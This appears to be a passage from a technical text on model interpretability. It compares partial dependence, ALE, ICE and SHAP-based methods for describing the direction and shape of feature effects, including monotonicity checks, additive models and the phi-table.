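Researchers can test these methods on simulated data, where the true function is known. In one of Apley's examples, 200 rows lie close to the line $x_2=x_1$ and the outcome is $x_1+x_2^2$. He fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. The PD curve for $x_1$ was much too high near $x_1=0.2$, because the tree overestimated the outcome in the empty corner where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high. The ALE curves were close to the true effects, a line for $x_1$ and a parabola for $x_2$. He then added noise and fitted a neural network to each of 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were accurate every time, while many of the PD curves were far off.

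Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, compared the methods on six additive functions with two to eight features. In each of 100 repetitions, they simulated 100 rows per feature, fitted a nearest-neighbour model, and measured the root mean squared error of each curve against the true component. They also tested their own variant of ALE, A2D2E, which estimates each row's slope from the corners of a small cube around it. The table gives the errors for two of the functions, where $u=2x-1$.

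| True function | Features | PD | ALE | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2^2$, with an unused $x_3$ | Independent | 0.031 | 0.109 | 0.089 |
| $x_1+x_2^2$, with an unused $x_3$ | Strongly dependent | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| $\sin(u_1)+u_2^2$ | Independent | 0.064 | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| $\sin(u_1)+u_2^2$ | Strongly dependent | 0.277 | 0.211 | 0.196 |

PD was the most accurate method on all six functions when the features were independent. When the first feature had correlations of about 0.98 with the others, ALE was more accurate than PD on four functions, and A2D2E was more accurate than PD on five. Those correlations are extreme, so PD is more robust to ordinary correlations than is commonly assumed. A2D2E is practical only for tables with few features, because a 20-dimensional cube has more than a million corners.

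The PD curve for $x_3$ showed a strong trend, although the true function doesn't use $x_3$. The curve still describes the fitted model correctly, because the model's predictions do change with $x_3$ when the other features stay fixed. A nearest-neighbour model averages the outcomes of similar rows, and changing $x_3$ changes which rows count as similar.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared PD and ALE curves with the corresponding curves of the true function. One of their functions was $x_1+x_2^2/2+x_1x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. They fitted well-tuned models to 1,250 rows, repeated the experiment 30 times, and obtained these mean squared errors for $x_1$ when they computed the curves on the training data:

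| Model | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairwise interactions | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| XGBoost | 0.281 | 0.016 |

The true PD curve is a straight line with slope 1 and variance 1, so an error of 0.281 is large. The additive model has the same form as the true function and extrapolates correctly into the empty regions. XGBoost can't do this, because a tree's predictions are constant beyond its last split.

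Heiß and colleagues also asked whether to compute the curves on training data or on data the model hasn't seen. Using training data introduced negligible bias. Using a held-out fifth of the rows instead nearly tripled the XGBoost ALE error, from 0.016 to 0.047, because each interval contained fewer rows.

### Rows that move against the average

A PD curve's slope is the average of the ICE curves' slopes, so it can be positive even if predictions fall for some rows. For example, the drug in an earlier section raised the predicted chance of recovery by 3.4 points on average but lowered it for the 10% of patients with an allergy.

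Goldstein and colleagues studied a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The PD curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, with perhaps a slight fall. When they shifted all the ICE curves to start at the same point, they saw that predictions rose with age in some neighbourhoods and fell in others. The differences reached about 14% of the range of prices. A plot of the slopes showed values close to zero below an age of about 60 and mixed signs above it. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms showed that the predicted price tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall where they had few.

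The relevant second feature is hard to find by eye in a table with 50 columns, so *regional effect* methods automate the search. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) introduced one for a single feature's PD curve. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) extended it into GADGET, which handles several features at once and also works with ALE and SHAP dependence plots.

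For PD, GADGET first subtracts each ICE curve's own average, so that only differences in shape remain. It then sums the squared distances between the individual curves and their average across all grid values. It tries every split on every candidate feature and keeps the one with the smallest combined total within the two parts. For example, four lines with slopes of 3, 3, −3 and −3 have an average of zero, so the squared distances at $x=1$ sum to 36. Separating the positive slopes from the negative ones reduces the sum to zero. The procedure repeats within each part until the remaining variation is small or the analyst has enough regions.

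Herbinger, Wright and colleagues tested GADGET on an outcome equal to $3x_1+x_3$ when $x_3$ is positive and $-3x_1+x_3$ otherwise, plus noise. They trained a small neural network on 500 rows with independent features. The overall PD curve for $x_1$ was nearly horizontal. GADGET split the data at $x_3=-0.003$, which removed 98.6% of the variation between the curves for $x_1$ and left one rising curve and one falling curve. With SHAP values, the slopes in the two regions were half as steep, because SHAP assigned half of the interaction to $x_3$.

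When the test was repeated with strongly correlated features, the ICE curves extended into regions without data, such as low $x_1$ with high $x_3$, where the network's predictions were unreliable. The ALE version still found the right feature and approximately the right split, and its curves stayed within the data.

A regional method can still miss a small group. If 1% of rows have a falling curve, separating them barely reduces the total variation, so the algorithm may choose another split. An ALE curve can hide such rows too, because it averages the differences within each interval. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes a way to show the individual differences behind that average. It links them across neighbouring intervals into separate paths for rows with similar values of the other features.

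### Checking monotonicity

An analyst can check whether a model is monotone in a feature by computing the differences between neighbouring points on every ICE curve. A single negative difference proves that the model isn't monotone increasing. Reporting the proportion of rows whose curves fall and the size of the largest fall is also useful, because a drop of €5 in a price model may not matter. The PD curve is not enough for this check, since it may rise everywhere while some individual curves fall.

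Finding no negative differences doesn't prove monotonicity. The prediction could dip between two grid values or fall for a combination of feature values that the table doesn't contain. Tree models avoid the first problem because one prediction from each gap between neighbouring cut-offs gives a row's complete ICE curve.

For a single tree, we can also check every possible row. Liu and colleagues write a tree as a set of rectangles, one for each leaf, each with a constant prediction. They compare every pair of leaves whose rectangles overlap in all features except the one of interest. The tree is monotone increasing in that feature if, in every such pair, the leaf with the higher values of the feature has at least as high a prediction. The tree used earlier to explain TreeSHAP predicts 10 for people under 40. For older people, it predicts 50 if their income is low and 20 if it is high. Moving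 from the younger leaf to either older leaf raises the prediction, so the tree is monotone increasing in age. Moving from low to high income lowers the prediction for older people and leaves it unchanged for younger people, so the tree is monotone decreasing in income.

A tree with 64 leaves has only 2,016 pairs of leaves to check. If every tree in a boosted ensemble passes, their sum is also monotone. An ensemble with some non-monotone trees may still be monotone, because a rise in one tree can outweigh a fall in another. Proving this can require checking a very large number of combinations.

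A monotonicity constraint avoids this work by making every tree monotone during training. Rejecting splits with predictions in the wrong order isn't enough, because later splits can reverse the order. Suppose a tree splits on debt and predicts a risk of 5% below the cut-off and 9% above it. A later split on income could divide the low-debt group into leaves of 4% and 11%, and some people's predicted risk would then fall from 11% to 9% as their debt rises. XGBoost prevents this by taking the midpoint of the first two predictions, 7%, as the maximum for later leaves on the low-debt side and the minimum for those on the high-debt side. This guarantees that predicted risk never falls as debt rises, for any possible row, but it is stricter than necessary and can make the model less accurate.

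### Locating a threshold

A jump appears as one unusually large difference between neighbouring points on an ICE curve. In the earlier example, predicted default risk jumps from 5% to 12% when debt reaches 40% of income. A grid with steps of 2 percentage points shows only which step contains the jump. The analyst can then halve that step repeatedly, each time keeping the half with the larger difference. Seven more predictions narrow the location to less than 0.02 percentage points. Halving also distinguishes a jump from a steep slope, because the difference along a slope shrinks in proportion to the step, while the difference across this jump stays at 7 percentage points.

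Finding a change of slope requires a second round of subtraction. In the earlier price model with a bend at 80 square metres, each step of 10 square metres adds €30,000 below the bend and €10,000 above it. Subtracting each increase from the next gives zero everywhere except at 80, where it gives −€20,000.

Averaging can hide a threshold. Suppose every applicant's predicted risk jumps by 7 points, but the jumps happen at different debt levels, spread evenly between 30% and 50% of income. The PD curve then climbs steadily across that range. Thresholds are therefore easier to find on individual or regional curves.

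For a tree ensemble, an analyst can list every cut-off for the feature and compute the average change in the predictions as the feature crosses it. Large ensembles often place many cut-offs close together, such as 39.8%, 40.1% and 40.3%, so it makes sense to add up the changes within a narrow window before ranking them. The result is exact for the fitted model, but another model trained on similar data might not have the same threshold.

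Uncertainty bands address that question. Heiß and colleagues separate the variance of a curve into a part from refitting the model on new data and a part from averaging over a limited number of rows. In one test with an overfitted XGBoost model, the total variance of a PD curve was 0.086, of which only 0.003 came from the choice of rows, so a band made by resampling rows with the model fixed would have missed nearly all the uncertainty. An analyst with only one dataset can refit the model on bootstrap samples, which are tables of the same size made by drawing rows at random with replacement. At each feature value, the band covers the middle 90% of the resulting curves. Recording where the largest jump occurs in each refitted curve also gives a range for the threshold.

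Such a band doesn't account for bias. In Heiß and colleagues' example with correlated features, the PD curve of the tuned XGBoost model had a mean squared error of 0.30 on validation data but a variance across refits of only 0.012, so the band would have been narrow and in the wrong place. Averaging the curves of models from five cross-validation folds generally reduced the variance, especially for overfitted models, but it can't correct a bias that all the models share.

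### Models with built-in curves

In an additive model, the effect curves are the model's own components. *dnamite* (2025), which describes a Python package, notes that a plotted component shows the feature's exact contribution to the prediction, before any conversion from log odds to a probability. Plotting it requires no averaging over rows and no unrealistic combinations of feature values. Statisticians call these models *generalised additive models* and traditionally fitted the components as smooth curves called splines. Later methods build the components from small trees or neural networks. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) was the first large-scale comparison of splines and trees for fitting them.

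The best-known tree version is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which also includes some pairwise interactions:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_j h_j(x_j)+\sum_{j,k}h_{jk}(x_j,x_k).$$

During training, the algorithm goes through the features in turn. For each one, it fits a shallow tree to the current errors using only that feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to $h_j$. After thousands of rounds, the trees for each feature add up to a single step curve. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) uses typical settings, with at most 256 intervals per feature, 10 automatically selected feature pairs and up to 5,000 rounds. Each $h_j$ is then a list of at most 256 numbers, and the analyst can find every fall or jump by subtracting neighbouring values.

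When a model includes interactions, the curve $h_j$ alone doesn't determine the direction of a feature's effect. Suppose moving from one age interval to the next raises the age curve by 0.3. The age–sex term changes by +0.1 for women and −0.1 for men, and the age–income term changes by between −0.1 and +0.2, depending on income. Each pair involves a different second feature, so both terms can take their lowest values in the same row. The smallest possible total change is therefore 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the prediction rises for everybody. Repeating this calculation for each interval shows exactly whether the effect is monotonic over all possible rows. Such an exact check is rarely practical for an ordinary boosted ensemble.

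In simulations in *Neural Additive Experts* (2026), an additive model with one small neural network per feature recovered the true curves when the data were additive. Correlation between features still limits what the curves show about the population. If two columns are always equal, training can assign the whole effect to either curve or split it between them without changing any prediction in the data. The curves then describe the fitted model exactly but don't show which feature matters in the world.

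### Accuracy of additive models

Using a model with readable curves has little downside if it predicts as well as the alternatives. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets, with tuning and four-fold cross-validation. EBMs had the best average rank in regression. Symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, came second, and its accuracy was not statistically significantly different from that of EBMs. In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage, but most of the other methods performed too similarly to be ranked reliably.

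That study included no black-box models, but *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) did, on regression datasets from the same public collection. EBMs ranked first among the interpretable models and ahead of XGBoost. Average ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the result doesn't cover classification. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) also compared additive models with black boxes. Billa and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

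Some of this accuracy depends on the interaction terms, as it did in Enouen and Liu's bike-rental example. *BAM* (2026) tested an additive model with only 15 components, each using two features. The model was about as accurate as additive models without interactions, and on some datasets it came close to additive models with interactions.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree, moving to an additive model and then to more complex ones, and measuring accuracy at each step. This shows how much accuracy the black box adds on the analyst's own dataset, which is more useful for choosing a model than an average rank across other datasets.

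## Can direction and shape be reported as numbers beside importance?

Analysts commonly add direction to a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP by colouring each bar according to the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, red if the correlation is positive and blue if it is negative. In a linear price model with a positive slope for floor area, the correlation is exactly 1, so the floor area bar is red.

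The sign is also right for curved effects if the model is monotone, the features are independent and the SHAP values are interventional. In an additive model where the feature's component never falls, the row with the larger feature value in any pair has at least as large a SHAP value, so the difference in feature values times the difference in SHAP values is never negative. The covariance is half the average of this product over random pairs of rows, so it can't be negative. Interactions don't change this result, because with independent features the SHAP values at each feature value average to the main effect, which never falls in a monotone increasing model.

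Colouring each importance bar by the sign of the correlation between a feature and its SHAP values fails when the effect is a symmetric U. If $f(x)=x^2$ and $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the SHAP values at $x$ and $-x$ are equal, so the correlation is zero. In a sample of 1,000 rows, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.04, so its sign, and therefore the bar's colour, depends on chance.

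A U-shaped curve that isn't centred on the data can have a strong correlation. If $x$ is uniform between −0.5 and 1, the correlation for the same model is +0.79, although the prediction falls with $x$ in a third of the rows. If $x$ is uniform between −1 and 0.5, the correlation is −0.79. Two analysts who applied the model to these two datasets would therefore give the feature opposite signs. Using ranks instead of raw values raises the correlation to 1 for every steadily increasing curve in an additive model, but it doesn't help with a U-shaped curve.

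With conditional SHAP, the correlation between a feature and its SHAP values can be strong but have the wrong sign. In the earlier model $x_1+3x_2$, whose features have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between $x_1$ and its SHAP values is −0.91, even though the coefficient of $x_1$ is positive.

### The φ-table

Kim and colleagues replace the bare sign with a regression coefficient and measures of its reliability. Their φ-table takes four steps:

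1. Compute SHAP values for a sample of rows and rank the features by mean absolute SHAP.
2. Keep the top $k$ features, for example five.
3. Rescale these features and the model's predictions to mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a linear regression of the predictions on the features.
4. Report each feature's importance and coefficient, with a standard error, a 95% confidence interval and a p-value. If the interval includes zero, label the direction "ambiguous".

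The regression describes the model's output $f(X)$, not the true outcome. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the feature goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the prediction when the other selected features are held fixed. The standard errors allow for the regression's errors being larger in some rows than in others, which is likely when a straight line approximates a curve.

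Two further numbers describe the regression as a whole. *Fidelity* is its $R^2$, the proportion of the variance in the predictions that it reproduces. *Stability* measures how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the rows and refits the regression. If $\hat\beta$ is the original list of coefficients and $\hat\beta^{(b)}$ the list from resample $b$, the relative change is

$$D^{(b)}=\frac{\|\hat\beta^{(b)}-\hat\beta\|}{\|\hat\beta\|},$$

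and stability is the average of $1/(1+D^{(b)})$. A typical change of 10% gives a stability of about 0.91.

When the features are independent, the population coefficient always has the same sign as the correlation between the feature and its interventional SHAP values, because both depend only on the feature's main effect. The φ-table has the advantage of also showing when the sign is uncertain or the straight line fits badly.

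Kim and colleagues prove that importance and direction can come apart with the model

$$f(X_1,X_2)=a\bigl(X_1^2-\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\bigr)+cX_2,$$

where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_1$ has a symmetric distribution. The model is additive, so its two terms are the SHAP values. If $a$ is large enough compared with $c$, feature 1 has the higher score. But its coefficient is proportional to

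$$\mathbb{E}[X_1f]=a\bigl(\mathbb{E}[X_1^3]-\mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[X_1]\bigr)+c\,\mathbb{E}[X_1]\,\mathbb{E}[X_2]=0,$$

because $X_1$ and $X_1^3$ both average zero. With normal features and $a=c=1$, the importance scores are 0.97 and 0.80, while the coefficients are 0 and 0.58. Fidelity is only 1/3, so the table also warns that the straight line misses most of the model.

### How often a clear direction is missing

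In a synthetic experiment, Kim and colleagues used a known function with two linear features, a symmetric curved feature and a pair of interacting features. The data also contained a correlated proxy, a redundant mixture of other features and pure noise. They repeated the experiment 100 times with 2,500 rows, 1,200 of which went into the φ-table. The rank correlation between SHAP importance and the size of the coefficient averaged 0.464, and about 56% of the selected features had no clear direction. The table always gave the linear features the right sign. In about 7% of cases, it gave a strong direction to features designed to have none.

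The 56% reflects the mix of features that the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary datasets. They also fitted random forests to seven real datasets, with 20 repetitions each. The results for bike rentals and for the output of a power plant differ most clearly:

| Average result | Bike Sharing | Combined Cycle Power Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Selected features with a clear direction | 64% | 100% |
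| Selected features that a ranking by coefficient would leave out | 34% | 0% |
| Fidelity | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Stability | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The power-plant model is almost linear, so a sign and a coefficient describe it well. But the zero in its second row is automatic, because the dataset has only four features and the table includes them all. In the bike-rental model, a straight line reproduces only 40% of the variance in the predictions, as one would expect if predicted rentals peak at two commuting times, as in the model Hiabu and colleagues studied.

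A small sample can also make a feature's direction ambiguous. With 100 rows in the regression, 22.5% of the power-plant features were ambiguous. For a dataset on aircraft-wing noise, the proportion fell from 16% with 100 rows to 1% with 300. More rows don't make a U-shaped effect linear, though, and fidelity hardly changed as the sample grew.

Outliers can hide a direction too. Suppose a feature is uniform between 2 and 4 in 99% of rows, and the prediction falls from 1 to −1 over that range. In the other 1% of rows, the feature is 100 and the prediction stays at −1. The prediction never rises, but the standardised coefficient is only −0.23 because the few extreme rows flatten the fitted line. In a random forest for Californian house prices, average household occupancy ranked second by SHAP importance, but its coefficient was −0.028, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.066, and its own stability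 was low, at 0.149. A few census areas have extremely high occupancy, so this result alone doesn't show whether the model's curve bends back or flattens.

Fidelity can be high when stability is low, and vice versa. For $f=X_1+X_2$, fidelity is perfect, but if the two features have a correlation of 0.99, a small error in estimating each feature's separate relation to the prediction can change the coefficients by 100 times as much. In the Californian data, fidelity averaged 0.78 and stability 0.64, while a model of concrete strength had a lower fidelity of 0.60 but a higher stability of 0.89.

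Kim and colleagues tested the confidence intervals using the real features and artificial outcomes. On six of the seven datasets, the intervals contained the reference coefficient at least 97% of the time, but on the Californian data only 75% of the time. The intervals also treat the fitted model and the selected features as fixed, so they don't cover the uncertainty from training a new model or selecting different features.

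A model with a more faithful table can predict less well. The table's fidelity was 0.59 for a support vector machine that explained 60% of the variance in actual bike rentals, but 0.44 for gradient boosting, which explained 93%.

The φ-table's main limit is that a linear coefficient can show that a feature has no overall direction but can't describe the shape of its effect. A symmetric U, a pure interaction and an unused feature can all have a coefficient of zero. Kim and colleagues suggest adding curved or interaction terms, or making separate tables for subgroups. A squared term would detect the U in their proposition, but the analyst has to choose the right terms or subgroups.

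### Regressions on SHAP values

Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, regresses the true outcome on the SHAP values instead of regressing the predictions on the features:

$$y_i=\phi_0+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k\,\phi_k^{(i)}+\varepsilon_i.$$

A coefficient near 1 means that the model has learned the feature's effect at the right size, while one near 0 means that the feature's contributions are noise. Suppose the outcome is $-3x$, the model has learned this exactly, and $x$ averages zero. The SHAP values are then also $-3x$, so the coefficient is 1. It would also be 1 for $3x$ or a U-shaped effect, because the SHAP values already contain the sign and the curve. The regression can therefore confirm that a U-shaped effect helps to predict the outcome, which an ordinary linear regression might miss. However, Joseph notes that the coefficients on the SHAP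 values don't show the direction of an effect.

The test needs rows held out from training, and their number must be limited if the model's error falls slowly as training rows are added. For example, if the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training rows, 10,000 training rows allow at most 100 test rows at a time. The analyst can rotate the rows through many training and test sets and take the median result.

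To report a direction, Joseph adds the *Shapley share coefficient*:

$$\Gamma_k=\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat\beta_k^{\text{lin}}\bigr)\cdot\text{average of }\frac{|\phi_k|}{\sum_l|\phi_l|}.$$

The second factor is the feature's average share of the absolute SHAP values. The sign comes from a separate linear model of the outcome. For a symmetric U, this sign depends on sampling noise, but the regression on SHAP values may still find the feature highly significant. A reader could then see "−0.40" with three stars and think the stars support the minus sign. The φ-table handles this case better because it can label the direction ambiguous. Joseph's linear model also describes the data, not the fitted model, in which the effect may have a different direction.

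Joseph tested the method on simulated and real randomised experiments in which the effect of a treatment varied between people. The machine learning models could learn complex effects well, but they differed substantially. A positive or negative sign describes the effect of a yes-or-no treatment better than the effect of a feature such as age, although the direction may still differ between people.

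*Sparse isotonic Shapley regression* sounds as if it might address direction, because "isotonic" means monotone. However, the monotonicity concerns the payoffs of coalitions. She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, looks for an increasing function $T$ that makes the transformed payoffs add up:

$$T\bigl(v(S)\bigr)\approx\sum_{j\in S}T(\beta_j),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the score of feature $j$. Suppose two features have payoffs of 3 and 4 alone and 5 together. With $T(x)=x^2$, the payoffs add up, since 9 + 16 = 25. The scores are then 3 and 4, apart from a choice of scale, whereas the ordinary Shapley values are 2 and 3. The method also limits how many features can have nonzero scores. The function $T$ takes a payoff such as $R^2$ as its input, not a temperature or an age. It can be increasing even if every feature has a U-shaped effect on the prediction.

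### Intervals for individual SHAP values

A single sign gives one answer for the whole dataset, whereas RuleSHAP gives an uncertainty interval for each feature in each row. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data by integrating Bayesian regression*, combine linear terms with yes-or-no rules in one model:

$$F(x)=a_0+\sum_k a_k\,r_k(x)+\sum_j b_j\,x_j.$$

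A rule $r_k$ equals 1 if a row meets certain conditions, such as "over 50 and female", and 0 otherwise. The rules come from a random forest that learns what a linear regression leaves unexplained. To limit overfitting, the forest trains on simulated outcomes drawn around its first predictions instead of the original outcomes. A Bayesian regression then shrinks most coefficients towards zero, with separate settings for rules and linear terms, and produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients. Each set gives its own SHAP values, and the middle 95% of these form the interval. RuleSHAP is a new model, so it can't add intervals to the explanations of an XGBoost model already in use.

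Spadaccini and colleagues tested it on simulated data with the outcome

$$y=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5+\text{noise}.$$

All features lay between 0 and 1, so the effect of $x_3$ was a symmetric U. Noise made up about 80% of the outcome's variance. In small samples, RuleSHAP recovered the linear effects better than the other methods but failed to detect the U, because a linear term can't represent that shape and there was too little evidence for the rules that could. A random forest and an older rule-based method recovered the U better, but they also found effects for features that had none. With several thousand rows, RuleSHAP estimated the U at least as well as they did.

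In a further test of three Bayesian methods, with 100 repetitions, RuleSHAP's intervals wrongly excluded zero least often for noise features and correctly excluded it most often for real effects. The researchers also applied RuleSHAP to 10,000 people from HELIUS, a Dutch health study, and added four noise features as a check. None of the four had a significant effect on predicted blood pressure or cholesterol. Predicted cholesterol rose with age overall but declined slightly among the oldest, and the difference between men and women was greatest above age 52. A single plus sign for age would not have shown the decline or the interaction with sex.

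An interval above zero, like the sign of a single SHAP value, doesn't show that the prediction would rise with the feature. To test direction, an analyst could compute the prediction at two values of the feature under each plausible set of coefficients, holding the other features fixed, and count how often the prediction is higher at the larger value.

*Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, a news item from the German research centre RC Trust, reports that Fokkema presented RuleSHAP at a data analysis conference in September 2026. It calls the computation of the Shapley values efficient. The formula for a rule's SHAP values is efficient, but fitting the model on a computing cluster took about six hours for 1,000 rows and almost five days for 5,000. Spadaccini and colleagues drew more samples than most users would need, so ordinary use should be faster.

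### Slopes and pairs of rows

Another possible number is the average slope, the mean of the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ over the data. For a smooth model with independent, normally distributed features, it equals the feature's coefficient in a linear regression, so it adds no information to the φ-table. For tree ensembles, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so the average is uninformative.

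*Derivative-based Shapley values* divide a payoff built from the model's first derivatives. The computation they require grows in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially. Their developers compared them numerically with SHAP, KernelSHAP and *activity scores*, another sensitivity measure, on examples from sensitivity analysis and machine learning. Derivatives alone don't solve the problem of direction, because squaring the slopes or taking their absolute values removes the sign, and averaging signed slopes gives zero for a symmetric U. Both versions also miss jumps, because the derivatives on either side of a jump don't include it.

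Comparing pairs of rows captures jumps as well as slopes. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, explain a row against a single reference row, such as a similar home that sold recently. Features outside the coalition take the reference row's values:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S}).$$

Dividing a feature's Shapley value by the difference between the feature's values in the explained row and the reference row gives a contribution per unit. In one example, a home is 430 square feet smaller than the reference home, which lowers the predicted price by $27,000, or about $63 per square foot. The *monotonicity rate* is the percentage of such pairs of rows in which this ratio has the expected sign, such as positive for floor area and negative for traffic noise.

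Xu and colleagues used a model of home prices in King County, Washington, to compare their pairwise method with seven other ways of computing Shapley values. The pairwise rates were the highest for floor area, building grade and traffic noise. For several features with positive effects, the rates generally rose as the rows in a pair became more similar.

Demand monotonicity implies that a pairwise Shapley value never has the wrong sign in a monotone model, so a single wrong sign proves that the model isn't monotone. The other methods in the comparison lack this guarantee because they subtract the SHAP values of two rows that may also differ in other features.

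But the rate is hard to interpret for two reasons. A pair with equal feature values counts as correct if the contribution is zero, as it always is in the pairwise method. If 90% of pairs have the same traffic noise, the rate is at least 90% even if every other pair has the wrong sign. A pair also counts as a failure if the feature values differ but the prediction doesn't. Suppose $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the prediction is constant except for a jump up at zero. Only about 5% of pairs that are 0.1 apart straddle the jump, so the rate for such pairs is about 5%, although the model is monotone.

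The table shows these measures for four of the earlier curves that have the same mean absolute SHAP, with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1 and pairs drawn at random.

| Component | Correlation with SHAP values | Average slope | Pairs that rise | Pairs that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| $2\lvert x\rvert-1$ | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| $x+1$ below zero, $x-1$ from zero up | −0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
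| $0.5\cdot\operatorname{sign}(x)$ | 0.87 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Rising pairs alone don't distinguish the last three curves. Adding the falling pairs identifies the step as monotone. For the broken line, the correlation and the average slope have opposite signs, because the prediction rises everywhere except for one large drop. The four numbers together distinguish all four curves. But the product $x_1x_2$, with independent features, has the same four numbers for $x_1$ as the V-shaped curve in the second row, although the main effect of $x_1$ in the product is flat.

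Numbers can describe a shape once the analyst knows what kind of shape it is. A V-shaped effect can be described by the location of its turning point and the slope on each side, and a step by the location and size of its jump. These numbers come from an effect curve, and they may differ between groups of rows if the feature interacts with others.
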